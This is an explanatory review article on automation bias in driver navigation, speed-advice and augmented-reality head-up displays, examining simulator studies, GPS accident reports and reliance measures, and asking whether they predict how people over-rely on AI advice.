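# Automation bias in driver guidance displays, and whether it predicts overreliance on AI advice

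## What counts as following a machine's advice too much?

Automation bias is the use of a machine's output as a substitute for one's own search and checking. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it in 1996, in a chapter on automated decision aids, and researchers have since studied it in cockpits, hospitals, control rooms and cars. A driver shows automation bias when she follows a navigation instruction to turn left without looking at the sign that forbids the turn. Someone may also show it by asking a chat assistant (a conversational AI that answers and advises but leaves the action to the user) when the last train goes, without checking the timetable. Whether the evidence on drivers predicts how people treat AI advice is an open question, and it is hard even to ask until "too much" means the same thing in both settings.

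### Systems that advise and systems that drive

The most familiar advisory display is satellite navigation, which gives spoken instructions, a map showing the route, or both. It relies on a stored map and an estimate of the car's position, so a road that closed last week, or a position error of a few metres, can make the next instruction wrong. Collision warnings use sensors to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast it is shrinking. They are silent for most of a drive and sound when the driver has little time left to act.

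European Union law requires new cars to give speed advice and sets a minimum accuracy for it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), every system must show the speed limit it works out from road signs, map data or both. It must also either warn a driver who exceeds that limit or cut engine power to hold the car to it. The driver can override the power cut by pressing the accelerator harder. In a road test with undamaged signs and clear weather, the displayed limit must be correct over at least 90% of the distance. Manufacturers must explain in the manual that drivers remain responsible for obeying the real limit.

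A head-up display projects information into the driver's forward view. It can show different kinds of advice, such as a speed, a turn arrow or a warning. Ordinary head-up displays put the graphics at a fixed spot on the windscreen, so the driver has to work out which side street the arrow refers to. An augmented-reality overlay removes that step by making graphics appear attached to objects or places in the real scene, so the arrow seems to lie on the road at the turning. *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces* (Vezzani, Strada and Bottino, 2026) explains that the car must track the driver's eyes, determine its own position, model its surroundings and correct for delay, all in real time. Unlike a voice, an overlay can therefore show the correct arrow but place it on the wrong street.

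True overlays are still uncommon in mass-produced cars. Volkswagen and Mercedes sell models with arrows drawn in perspective, but the companies have published too little for Vezzani and colleagues to judge how firmly the graphics are tied to the scene. Researchers study full-windscreen displays mostly in simulators.

All these displays leave the driving to the driver. The usual boundary between such displays and driving automation comes from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The standard defines automation as performing part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis. This excludes systems that inform, alert or warn. It also excludes automatic emergency braking, because a momentary intervention does not change who is driving. It includes partial automation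 (Level 2), in which the car steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching. There is a similar division in AI products between chat assistants, which give advice, and agents, which carry out tasks while the user approves or supervises.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Under Mosier and Skitka's definition, a person shows automation bias when she uses a machine's output instead of looking for herself before deciding. Writers on AI often use the term more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University, defines it as the tendency to "over-rely on an automated system". The difference matters when the machine is right. A driver who follows a correct instruction without looking has shown automation bias in the original sense, even though she came to no harm. Under the looser definition, one must first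 decide whether she relied on the machine too much, which is the question in dispute. The original definition is more useful because a researcher can establish that people skipped the check and then ask separately whether skipping it was a mistake.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments with students, defines an omission error as missing a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated directive without verifying it, or despite contrary information. Three other terms describe behaviour that may or may not end in an error.

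| Term | Meaning | In a car | With a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Acting on machine advice that is wrong | Turning the wrong way into a one-way street on a spoken instruction | Quoting to a customer a refund rule that the assistant made up |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the machine gave no prompt | Driving on at the old speed because the display missed a new, lower limit | Leaving a harmful contract clause in place because the assistant's list of risks left it out |
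| Complacency | Checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants | Hardly ever reading speed signs, though the displayed limit is often wrong | Opening one cited source in fifty, though one in ten does not support the answer |
| Compliance | Acting when the system advises or warns | Braking when the collision alarm sounds | Seeing a doctor because the assistant recommends it |
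| Reliance on silence | Not acting because the system says nothing | Not braking because no alarm has sounded | Making no changes to a program because the assistant found no bugs in it |

Compliance and reliance on silence describe what a person does, whether the machine is right or wrong. Compliance is a commission error when the advice was wrong, and reliance on silence is an omission error when there was something to report. Complacency describes how often a person checks, and a complacent driver may go for years without an error.

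The distinction between compliance and reliance on silence comes from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. It matters because one machine's alarms and silences can deserve very different amounts of trust. Suppose that one situation in 1,000 is a real hazard, and that a warning system catches 95% of hazards and sounds falsely in 1% of harmless situations. In 1,000 situations, it will give about ten false alarms and roughly one true one, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. Its silence is wrong only about once in 20,000 times. A driver who gives its alarms little weight but trusts its silence is therefore judging the system quite well.

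The word "reliance" often means different things in the two literatures. Human-factors researchers often use it for taking a system's silence to mean that nothing is wrong, whereas in papers on AI it usually means accepting the advice, which is closer to compliance.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid was right on 88 events, missed six and gave a wrong directive on six. The aided students knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always accurate, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with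 0.18 for the students without an aid.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. The aided students gave about eleven more correct responses where the aid was right and about six fewer where it failed. Anyone who looked only at the failures would conclude that the aid made the students worse at the task.

Errors of this kind need not be foolish. Suppose a display picks the right one of two turnings 90% of the time, and a driver would pick correctly 80% of the time unaided. She will be right 90% of the time if she always follows the display, but only 80% of the time if she overrules it whenever she disagrees. If the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree at 26 junctions in every 100, and the display will be right at 18 of those.

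Now give her a way of checking, such as comparing the instruction with the road signs. Say that the check catches 60% of wrong advice but also leads her to reject 5% of right advice. Her score becomes

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.855 + 0.060 = 0.915,

or 91.5%. Over 1,000 junctions the check prevents 60 wrong turns and causes 45 new ones, a net saving of 15. That is one error avoided for every 67 checks or so, and checking therefore pays only if an error costs more than about 67 times as much as a check. A half-second glance passes this test easily when a wrong turn costs two minutes. If it takes two minutes to verify a chat assistant's answer, with the same rates of success, the check is worth making only when a wrong answer would cost more than about two and a quarter hours.

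This result depends on how reliable the machine is and how good the check is. With a display that is right 80% of the time, the same check adds eight percentage points to accuracy and is worthwhile if an error is more than 12.5 times as bad as the burden of making a check. Above about 92% reliability, the check does harm because it leads the driver to reject more right advice than wrong advice. A no-entry sign is close to the best evidence a driver can have, and a check that caught 95% of wrong advice and never rejected right advice would be 9.5 percentage points more accurate than blindly following a display that is right 90% of the time. Some errors, such as entering a motorway in the wrong direction, are serious enough to justify almost any useful check.

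So following wrong advice does not by itself show that someone followed it too readily, though AI researchers often write as though it does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how experimenters measure reliance, describes overreliance as the acceptance of incorrect AI advice. By that standard, a stranger in a town without street signs over-relies whenever an out-of-date map misleads her. A narrower definition, which fits the arithmetic better, counts accepting wrong advice as overreliance only if the person could have caught the error with the evidence and time available. This definition requires experimenters to show that the evidence was there. Skitka could show this because accurate gauges were on the same screen as the wrong directives. In many studies of AI advice, it is much less clear what an ordinary participant could have noticed.

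### Two numbers for comparing studies

Most experiments on AI advice borrow their design from research on human advisers, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). A "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. The basic measure is the adherence rate, the share of advice the judge follows, calculated separately for correct and wrong advice. Discrimination is adherence to correct advice minus adherence to wrong advice, in percentage points. It is zero for a judge who follows all advice or none.

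Reporting only adherence to wrong advice can make a driver who ignores most good advice look careful. For example, one driver with the 90% display from the example above might follow 30% of its advice, whether right or wrong, while another follows 95% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong. The first driver follows half as much wrong advice, but she ends up on the right road at only 34% of junctions, compared with 89.5% for the second.

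A milder version of the first driver appears in real data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on skin lesions, deepfake videos, hotel reviews and other material. People kept their first judgment 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, but they adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when the AI contradicted them and was right. Per 100 cases, the AI disagreed with people correctly in about 21 and wrongly in about 13. Switching to the AI's answer every time would have produced 21 correct decisions in those cases. People actually made between 17 and 18.

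In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical specifications, with explanations. The second group made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%), but judging by the adherence rates, the extra information hardly changed how well people could tell the AI's correct advice from its mistakes.

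| Study | Setting | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students in a flight simulation | 94% | 65% | 29 points |
| Mishra and colleagues | Car prices, overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| Mishra and colleagues | Car prices, separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 65% | 13 points |
| Berger and colleagues | Ten datasets, only where the AI contradicted the person | 34% | 20% | 14 points |

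The better-informed participants agreed with the AI more often, and their scores rose because it was usually right. Agreeing every time would have raised their scores further, to 75%. Skitka's students accepted wrong advice as often as this group did, but they were more than twice as good at telling it from correct advice. The two groups would look equal if we compared only the column for wrong advice.

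The figures from Berger and colleagues cover only cases in which the AI contradicted a judgment the person had already made, whereas the other rows include advice people would have agreed with anyway. The 20% is therefore not evidence that people in those datasets were three times as wary as the students in the simulator. Percentage points also understate differences near the ends of the scale. Adherence rates of 99% for good advice and 89% for bad differ by ten points, as do rates of 55% and 45%, but the first pair reflects more than four times as much ability to tell good advice from bad under signal detection theory, the statistical framework Berger and colleagues use.

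## Do drivers follow directions that the road contradicts?

Telling drivers to turn where a road sign forbids it is a fair test of overreliance. Kennedy (2012), in *Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Driving Task*, ran this test in a simulator. Participants had to follow six spoken directions to reach a destination. The first five were correct, but the last told them to turn left at a junction with a clearly visible "no left turn" sign. About four in five participants made the turn.

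### One wrong turn, three percentages

Kennedy wrote in her thesis that 59 of 76 participants, or 77.6%, failed to detect the sign. In a later paper, *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes cite the 2013 conference version of the experiment. In that version, 79.5% of participants made the illegal turn, and 72.7% of those who turned said they did so because of the device.

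The percentages could differ because missing a sign is not the same as turning past it, but 79.5% cannot be a share of 76 people, since 60 of 76 is 78.9% and 61 is 80.3%. For samples of up to 100, both later percentages are possible only if 66 of 83 people turned and 48 of those 66 cited the device. The conference version therefore probably included seven people whom the thesis left out.

| What the figure counts | Source | Percentage | People |
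|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the sign | Kennedy | 77.6% | 59 of 76 |
| Made the illegal turn | Kennedy and colleagues | 79.5% | 66 of 83 (reconstructed) |
| Gave the device as the reason, among those who turned | Kennedy and colleagues | 72.7% | 48 of 66 (reconstructed) |

However the results are interpreted, about 58% of the participants both turned and gave the device as their reason. If every participant also obeyed the five correct directions, they followed correct directions at most about 20 percentage points more often than the wrong one, compared with 29 points for Skitka's students. But the students knew their aid could be wrong, whereas the drivers got their one wrong direction immediately after five correct ones.

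Kennedy tried to make the drive more or less mentally demanding by varying traffic density, but this did not work. The experiment also does not show how much of the error the aid caused, because she describes no group that drove without it. People following the same six turns from a written list might have missed the sign just as often.

A later experiment shows how much such a group can matter. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had 60 people with no pilot training land a simulated aircraft. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove towards the runway and onto it. Of the people who only monitored an automated landing, 85% missed the truck, as did 75% of those who flew by hand. Each group had 20 people, so the difference was two people. The group that steered while automation controlled the speed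 did best, and half of them missed the truck.

Jonsson, Harris and colleagues made a similar comparison in a car simulator in *Got Info?*. They divided 60 drivers into three groups. One group had an information system that was always accurate, one had a system that was 70% accurate, and one had no system.

### Did the drivers overrule the sign or miss it?

Someone who turns left past a sign may have seen it and trusted the device over it, or may never have noticed it. Most of Kennedy's participants seem to have missed it. At most 17 of the 76 people in the thesis saw the sign, so no more than that could have knowingly ignored it. On the reconstruction above, 17 of the 83 people in the conference version did not turn. The two totals would match if everyone who noticed the sign obeyed it and everyone who missed it turned. But matching totals do not prove that these were the same 17 people.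 If they were, the seven extra participants in the conference version would all have turned, whether or not they saw the sign.

David Large and Gary Burnett of the University of Nottingham found something similar while studying GPS voices. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Trustworthy Is The Voice of Your GPS?* describes their experiment, published in 2014. Participants drove in a simulator for about an hour with one of two commercially available male voices. People in an earlier survey had rated one voice high in trustworthiness and the other low. Near the end of the drive, the road signs at a junction indicated a left turn, but the device told the driver to turn right.

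Drivers who followed the device were more confident in their choice if it had the trustworthy voice, and those who followed the signs were more confident if it had the other voice. Drivers reported their confidence in a questionnaire after the drive, so this finding does not establish that the voice changed which way they turned. Eight of the drivers who followed the device said they had not seen the sign at all, although Large and Burnett had designed it to be conspicuous and placed it directly in front of them. Among these eight, those who had heard the trustworthy voice trusted the device more.

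Both experiments depend on what people said afterwards, and someone who has just driven past a sign has a reason to say she never saw it. She might also have seen it and forgotten. *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task* (Kennedy, 2021) reviews evidence against forgetting. The psychologist Ulric Neisser showed people a film in which a woman with an umbrella walks through a ball game. Those he asked about her after an extra 30 seconds were no less likely to report her than those he asked at once.

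Eye tracking would not fully settle the matter, because people can look straight at an object without noticing it. In another experiment that Kennedy reviews, viewers counted basketball passes while a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. Those who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about a second on average, roughly as long as those who reported it. An eye tracker could therefore show that a driver never looked towards the sign, but not that she saw it and chose to ignore it.

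If most of these drivers did miss the sign, they made a commission error without weighing the device's directions against the evidence. Such an error is automation bias in Mosier and Skitka's original sense. The British guidance site Safe Driving for Life, in *How 'looking but not seeing' affects your driving* (2021), also says that motorists who drive past "road closed" signs fail to notice them. It is less clear why drivers miss the sign, though Kennedy and colleagues later noted that participants who found the drive mentally undemanding were more likely to miss it.

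### When drivers learn that the information is often wrong

The people at the forbidden turn had little reason to suspect the directions, because every earlier one had been right. *Driver acceptance of unreliable traffic information in familiar and unfamiliar settings* (Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz, 1997) studied drivers who found out during a trip that their information was unreliable. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) gives the full account.

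The 48 participants, all used to driving in Seattle, sat in front of two screens. One showed film of the road ahead and the other a touch-screen map. Every route had seven stretches of road, and before entering each one the driver had to ask the system how heavy its traffic was. Drivers started each trip with a $15 bonus. They lost between 5 cents and $2.14 for each stretch that was not on the best route, depending on the time lost, and half of what remained for each stretch with heavy traffic.

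Every driver first made two trips with accurate information. On two later trips, the system gave wrong information on two in seven stretches for half the drivers (71% accuracy) and on four in seven for the others (43%). Half the trips were in Seattle and half were in "New City", an invented place that had the same road network with the map rotated by 90 degrees and different scenery.

Drivers kept using the system when it was 71% accurate. Their trust fell after a wrong report and recovered after correct ones. At 43% accuracy, trust recovered less, and drivers came to rate their self-confidence above their trust in the system. They also asked more questions when the information was unreliable, averaging 34.8 per trip compared with 27.3 when it was accurate. The extra questions seem to show the opposite of complacency, although drivers could put them only to the system that had given the wrong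 information.

Drivers made worse use of accurate traffic information in a familiar city. On the accurate trips, they lost an average of $10.34 of their bonus in Seattle, which they knew, and $8.67 in the unfamiliar New City. They asked for about the same amount of information in both places but used it less well in Seattle, probably because they preferred their own idea of where the traffic would be. People in Berger and colleagues' datasets often made the same error with AI advice.

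Earlier studies summarised by the Federal Highway Administration had produced conflicting results on whether familiarity with the roads matters. Bonsall and Parry found that drivers accepted less advice as they got to know an invented road network, while Allen and colleagues found no effect of familiarity in a real one. Allen's team suspected that all their drivers, including those classed as locals, were fairly new to the area.

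The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of whether drivers follow bad advice. The accurate trips always came first, so the effect of accuracy is hard to separate from practice and fatigue. Drivers lost more money when the information was wrong, but that would have happened even if they had followed it exactly as before, because anyone who believes a false report of light traffic loses money. Drivers could see that the system was wrong only once they were already in the jam, so Kantowitz and colleagues measured how people treat a source after it has been wrong, not whether they notice evidence against it in time. The researchers advised designers to keep accuracy above 71%, but they tested nothing between 43% and 71%, so the point at which drivers give up on a system could lie anywhere in that range.

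Kennedy and colleagues told drivers in advance how reliable a navigation aid was. Their 41 participants, all students, played ambulance drivers who had to collect three patients and return to the hospital within 950 seconds. They first spent twelve minutes studying the best route on a map and in images of the turns. Each then drove twice, once after being told the aid was 75% reliable and once after being told it was 95% reliable. The aid's fourth direction differed from the route they had learned, but they could still have completed the trip by following it.

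The stated reliability made no statistically significant difference. At 75%, drives took an average of 510 seconds and 13 people ran out of time; at 95%, the figures were 483 seconds and 8 people. The order of the drives mattered much more. Fifteen people ran out of time on their first drive and six on their second, and the average time spent standing still fell from 94 seconds to 45. Kennedy and colleagues concluded that people discovered on the first drive that the aid was unreliable, and abandoned it sooner on the second whatever the experimenter had told them.

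That may be right, but they measured speed, time and distance, and did not report how often anyone obeyed a direction. People might also have done better the second time simply because they had practised. And 41 drivers are too few to rule out an effect of the stated reliability. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in driving time runs from 61 seconds shorter to 114 seconds longer at the lower reliability, on drives of about eight minutes. The result is weak evidence that a warning about reliability has no effect, and somewhat better evidence that people can quickly stop using a device when they have another way to find the route, as these drivers did because they had just studied it.

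### Speed advice that looks wrong

Drivers who get speed advice can see the traffic that the advice is meant to suit. In *Lessons in Cooperation*, Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) had 16 people each drive one car in a simulated line of 40 on a single-lane ring road, where the other 39 drove automatically. After 90 seconds without advice, a red line on the speedometer showed a recommended speed, with a green band around it as a margin. Each driver tried nine versions of the system and gave an interview after each one.

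The study cannot show how often drivers would ordinarily follow the advice, because the experimenters told participants to follow it unless they judged it unsafe. The interviews do show what made people want to disobey. Drivers disliked sudden changes and speeds that did not fit the traffic around them. When the recommended speed was very low, one said it was "causing a pile up", and another felt pressure from the long line of cars behind. Some drivers ignored the advice completely.

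The slow speeds may still have been correct. The system was meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which cars brake, bunch up and accelerate again, and a car that holds back can stop such a wave from spreading. A companion paper, *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), reports that improved versions of the system did up to 40% better than the baselines with human drivers, on a score combining speed and steadiness. A driver sees the gap in front of her and the queue behind, but not the wave, so she may wrongly conclude that the road contradicts advice that helps the whole line of cars.

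All 16 participants were volunteers recruited at the researchers' university, with an average age of about 24. Their complaints show that drivers do not accept advice indiscriminately, even when told to follow it, but not how often commuters would disobey.

### Accidents in the news

A wrong turn in a simulator costs at most a few dollars. On real roads, people have followed directions against strong evidence when much more was at stake. According to Slate's *It Wasn't Me, Officer, It Was My GPS* (2010), a series of British motorists drove into a ford swollen by heavy rain without noticing the water or the road-closure signs. Kennedy and colleagues recount that Apple Maps gave drivers a route to the terminal at Fairbanks airport in Alaska that ran along the main runway, and that so many followed it, past several signs and a gate, that the airport had to barricade the access road. Near Herisau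 in Switzerland, cars and delivery trucks looking for a residential street keep getting stuck on a steep gravel track that is closed to vehicles, according to *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation.

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) compiled the largest collection of such cases for *Understanding "Death by GPS"*. They asked police departments and American safety agencies for records, found that nobody kept an authoritative database, and turned to newspapers. They searched for English-language reports published from 2010 onwards. After they removed opinion columns and duplicate accounts, 158 incidents remained. Heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"*, a German news summary of the analysis, reports 52 deaths.

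Single-vehicle crashes were the most common type of incident, followed by vehicles getting stranded. Missing information about the road, such as its surface or condition, contributed to more than 24% of the incidents. The more serious incidents were more likely to involve distraction by the device. A driver who crashes while looking at a screen has not necessarily followed bad advice, so the 158 cases can't all be counted as automation bias.

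Nor can the collection show how often drivers follow a direction that the road contradicts. That rate is a fraction:

rate = contradicted directions that drivers followed ÷ contradicted directions that drivers received.

Nobody has counted how many directions drivers receive that the road contradicts, so the share they follow is unknown. Suppose, generously, that all 158 incidents involved a driver following such a direction, and that there were no other cases. If drivers received 10,000 of these directions over the same period, they followed 1.6% of them, which would suggest a common weakness. If they received ten million, they followed 0.0016%, which would suggest a very rare event.

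The numerator is unreliable too. Lin and colleagues warn that newspapers favour newsworthy events, and a tourist who drives into the sea is more newsworthy than one who loses ten minutes on a closed road. Drivers who see the water and brake do not appear in the news, so collections like this one consist almost entirely of people who followed the advice, however rarely drivers in general do so. To show that navigation devices make accidents more likely, we would also need to know how often people with paper maps, or no map, drive into fords or get stuck on tracks.

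Questionnaires have a similar problem. A commuter whose device misled her once in 5,000 directions and a visitor whose device misled him once in 50 will both say it has happened to them. And if most people who drive past a sign never notice it, many will have nothing to report.

Researchers may be able to measure an adherence rate at places like Herisau, where the same wrong direction sends one vehicle after another to the same closed track. They could record how many drivers arrive at the sign with that direction on their device, and how many of those drivers go past it. The rate would apply only to that piece of wrong advice at that spot.

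### What drivers do on ordinary journeys

Barry Brown and Eric Laurier studied video recordings of fifteen everyday journeys with satellite navigation. They found five kinds of "normal troubles", which, according to Lin and colleagues, concerned the destination, the route, the maps and sensors, the timing of instructions, and the inflexibility of the device. The drivers worked out what an instruction had to mean at the junction in front of them, and corrected it when it did not fit. Lin and colleagues also describe tests of commercial devices by Hipp and colleagues, who found that the devices coped badly when drivers left the planned route on purpose, which drivers only do if they are willing to overrule the device.

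Leshed and colleagues, however, observed and talked to people who used satellite navigation, and concluded that it left them disengaged from their surroundings. Fifteen journeys are also too few to rule out a rare failure. If drivers followed a contradicted direction on one journey in a hundred, there would be an 86% chance of seeing no example in fifteen.

The same person can therefore correct her device every week and still drive past a no-left-turn sign. In most cases where drivers resisted advice, something prompted them to doubt it: an instruction that made no sense at the junction, a route they had just learned, or a queue of cars building up behind. At Kennedy's junction, the left turn was where the voice had said it would be. Only the sign showed that the turn was prohibited, and nothing else would have prompted a driver who wasn't already checking to look for it.

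## Does drawing guidance onto the road make people follow it more?

If drivers follow an arrow drawn onto the street more readily than a spoken direction, a wrong arrow will do more harm than a wrong spoken direction. We have some reason to expect this, because people wearing headsets have followed wrong arrows almost every time. But we found no experiment that gave wrong overlay guidance to people driving a car or a simulator. The available evidence comes from headset users, pilots, people watching videos of roads, and drivers whose overlays were always right.

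### What a cue in the scene saves

Research on these cues mostly concerns visual search, such as finding one vehicle in a full car park. If the target looks much like everything around it, people have to inspect objects one at a time, and on average they find it after inspecting half of them. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, write the time this takes as

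search time = a + nT/2,

where n is the number of other objects, T is the time it takes to reject one, and a is the time it takes to confirm the target and respond. An arrow that points straight at the target leaves one object to inspect, which cuts the time to a + T.

With about 48 objects at roughly 0.4 seconds each, the arrow saves more than nine seconds of looking. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, a cue that was always right cut the search from ten seconds to five. Someone who wants to be even faster has little left to skip except confirming the cue, which is the step that would catch a wrong one.

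Cues that stay in one place on the display save the viewer less effort than cues drawn onto the scene. If a small map marks the target, she has to work out where that spot is in the room. If the display shows a picture of the target, she still has to search for it, although a distinctive colour or size may let her ignore some of the other objects.

The equation also leaves out a benefit of searching. A driver searching for the right side street looks at several streets and their signs, and may happen to notice a no-entry sign. An arrow drawn on the road gives her less reason to look elsewhere. So the property that makes a cue useful when it is right should also make it more harmful when it is wrong. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack principle, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

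### Arrows that pointed at the wrong object

Warden and colleagues tested the idea on 56 psychology students wearing an augmented-reality headset. The researchers placed 48 objects around the room, each made of five coloured toy bricks. Before each search, the headset showed the target for five seconds. The student then had to find it, look straight at it and press a button. Each student did 12 searches without help and 12 with each of three cues: a green arrow that kept pointing at the target as the student's head turned, a map, and a picture of the target. The map and picture stayed in fixed positions on the display.

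For half the students, the cues were always right. For the other 28, the target was missing from the room in two of the 12 searches with each cue (17%), and the arrow or map marked a decoy that differed from the target in two respects, such as colour and shape. The right response was to select a blue block that meant "not present". The researchers had told these students that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

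When the arrow was right, the students chose correctly 89% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 13% of the time. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% to 43%. (The paper also gives 57% as the share of correct "not present" responses with the picture, but that must be the share of errors. The 28 students made 56 of these searches between them, and 24 correct responses out of 56 is 43%.)

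If every error with a wrong arrow was a choice of the decoy, the students followed 89% of right arrows and 87% of wrong ones. Their discrimination was then about two percentage points, compared with 29 for the students in Skitka's flight simulation. They took longer when the arrow was wrong, so some seem to have hesitated before choosing the decoy.

Even so, the arrow was the better cue overall. Ten right arrows and two wrong ones give an average accuracy of

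(10 × 0.89 + 2 × 0.13) ÷ 12 = 76%,

compared with 74% for the picture, and searches with the arrow were about 15 seconds faster. If accuracy with right and wrong cues stayed the same, the picture would do better only when fewer than about 77% of the cues were right. Always obeying the arrow would have produced a higher score (83%) than the students achieved by sometimes departing from it.

Students did almost exactly as badly when the map marked the wrong object as when the arrow did, although the arrow was anchored to the room and the map was fixed to the display. Unlike either of those cues, the picture still showed the true target on the trials counted as wrong, so a student could compare it directly with the decoy. With the arrow or map, she had to compare the decoy with her memory of an object she had last seen several seconds earlier. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people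 follow a cue that picks out a location and that they catch more errors when the evidence is in view, but weak evidence that drawing the cue into the scene makes people more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

Not all of these errors were overreliance in the narrow sense, either. Without any cue, the students were right only 65% of the time, so some who accepted the decoy probably couldn't tell it from the target. Warden and colleagues designed the objects to be hard to tell apart, whereas a no-entry sign looks nothing like an open road. The students were also not driving, and their mistakes had no consequences. Each student saw only two wrong arrows, so the 13% represents about seven correct responses.

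The researchers also spaced the objects widely enough that the arrow could not seem to point at a neighbouring one. On the road, two side streets may be so close together that the arrow seems to point at the wrong one, and the experiment does not show how people respond to a slightly misplaced arrow.

### Pilots who missed an aircraft on the runway

In an earlier experiment, as Warden and colleagues describe it, Yeh and Wickens (2001) gave soldiers a cue to possible enemy targets that was 85% reliable. The cue appeared either on a conventional hand-held screen or as an anchored arrow in a headset. The headset arrow helped more when it was right and did more harm when it marked something that was not a target. Both displays gave a location, so this experiment tests anchoring better than the comparison between the arrow and the picture does. But the hand-held screen also made the soldiers look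 down, so the experiment does not separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of having the cue in front of their eyes.

The soldiers with headset cues also missed more of the dangerous targets that had no cue. This is called attentional tunnelling, when someone attends to a display or cued spot so closely that they miss other visible events. Unlike following a wrong cue, it can happen when the guidance is correct. For example, an arrow may show a driver the right street but make her less likely to see a cyclist crossing it.

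Researchers first described the problem in pilots. *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays* (Wickens and Ververs, 1998) traces it to a 1980 experiment by Fischer, Haines and Price. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) recounts the experiment, in which pilots were landing when another aircraft unexpectedly taxied onto the runway. They took longer to respond with a head-up display than with instruments below the windscreen, and two of the eight did not notice the aircraft. The two displays also differed in format, which could have explained the result. Wickens and Long later used identical symbols in both positions, and pilots were still slower to respond to the aircraft when the symbols were head-up.

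Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled all the studies they could find that compared the same information on head-up and head-down displays. Pilots did better with the head-up display on most tasks, and were worse at detecting events during the final approach only when the events were entirely unexpected. For a driver who has just had a run of correct directions, a sign that forbids the next one may be just as unexpected.

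It is less clear whether anchoring the graphics to the scene increases tunnelling. Fadden and colleagues found an overall advantage for "conformal" symbols, which line up with what they represent, such as an outline drawn around the real runway. But Warden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of aircraft displays as finding that pilots with conformal symbols were worse at noticing events the display did not show.

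These findings may differ because the graphics were attached to different things. According to de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, pilots seem less likely to miss unexpected events when symbols line up with real objects, such as an outline drawn over the runway. They seem more likely to miss them when the display draws a tunnel through the air to fly along, which is compelling but matches nothing outside the aircraft. A box around a pedestrian is like the runway outline, because a driver looking at the box is also looking at the pedestrian. A coloured route drawn along the road is more like the tunnel. If the comparison holds, drivers are more likely to miss unexpected events with navigation overlays than with hazard markers.

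Findings about pilots may well not apply to drivers. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard point out that pilots mostly look at cloud and open sky, while drivers face fast-moving objects close by. Drivers are also a more varied group. Unlike drivers, most pilots have to pass a yearly medical examination that includes vision tests, as *Head-Up Displays*, a conference paper on the technology, notes.

### Wrong markers in videos of real roads

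The closest thing to a test of wrong overlays on drivers is an online experiment by Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues (2021), *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards*. The 100 licensed drivers who took part did no driving in the experiment. They watched short dashboard-camera videos of near-collisions on their own computers and pressed a key to show whether the hazard was on the left or the right. In some videos, an expanding red ring appeared for a sixth of a second as the hazard began. The ring surrounded the hazard half the time and something harmless on the other side the rest of the time.

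| Marker | Correct side chosen | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 542 ms |
| Ring on the hazard | 88.2% | 479 ms |
| Ring on a harmless object | 76.1% | 600 ms |
| Bar along the bottom edge, giving no location | 85.2% | 481 ms |

A correctly placed ring made people faster, but no more so than a bar that flashed at the bottom of the video to signal that something was happening, without showing where. People gave slightly more correct answers with the ring than with the bar, a difference of three percentage points. A wrongly placed ring reduced correct answers by 11 percentage points compared with no marker.

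The viewers could have avoided that damage by treating the ring as an alert and ignoring its position, which was wrong half the time and so gave no information about which side the hazard was on. They would then have scored the same with right and wrong rings. Instead, their scores differed by 12 points, which suggests that the ring drew their attention whether they wanted it to or not. An overlay could mislead drivers in this way even if they had stopped trusting it.

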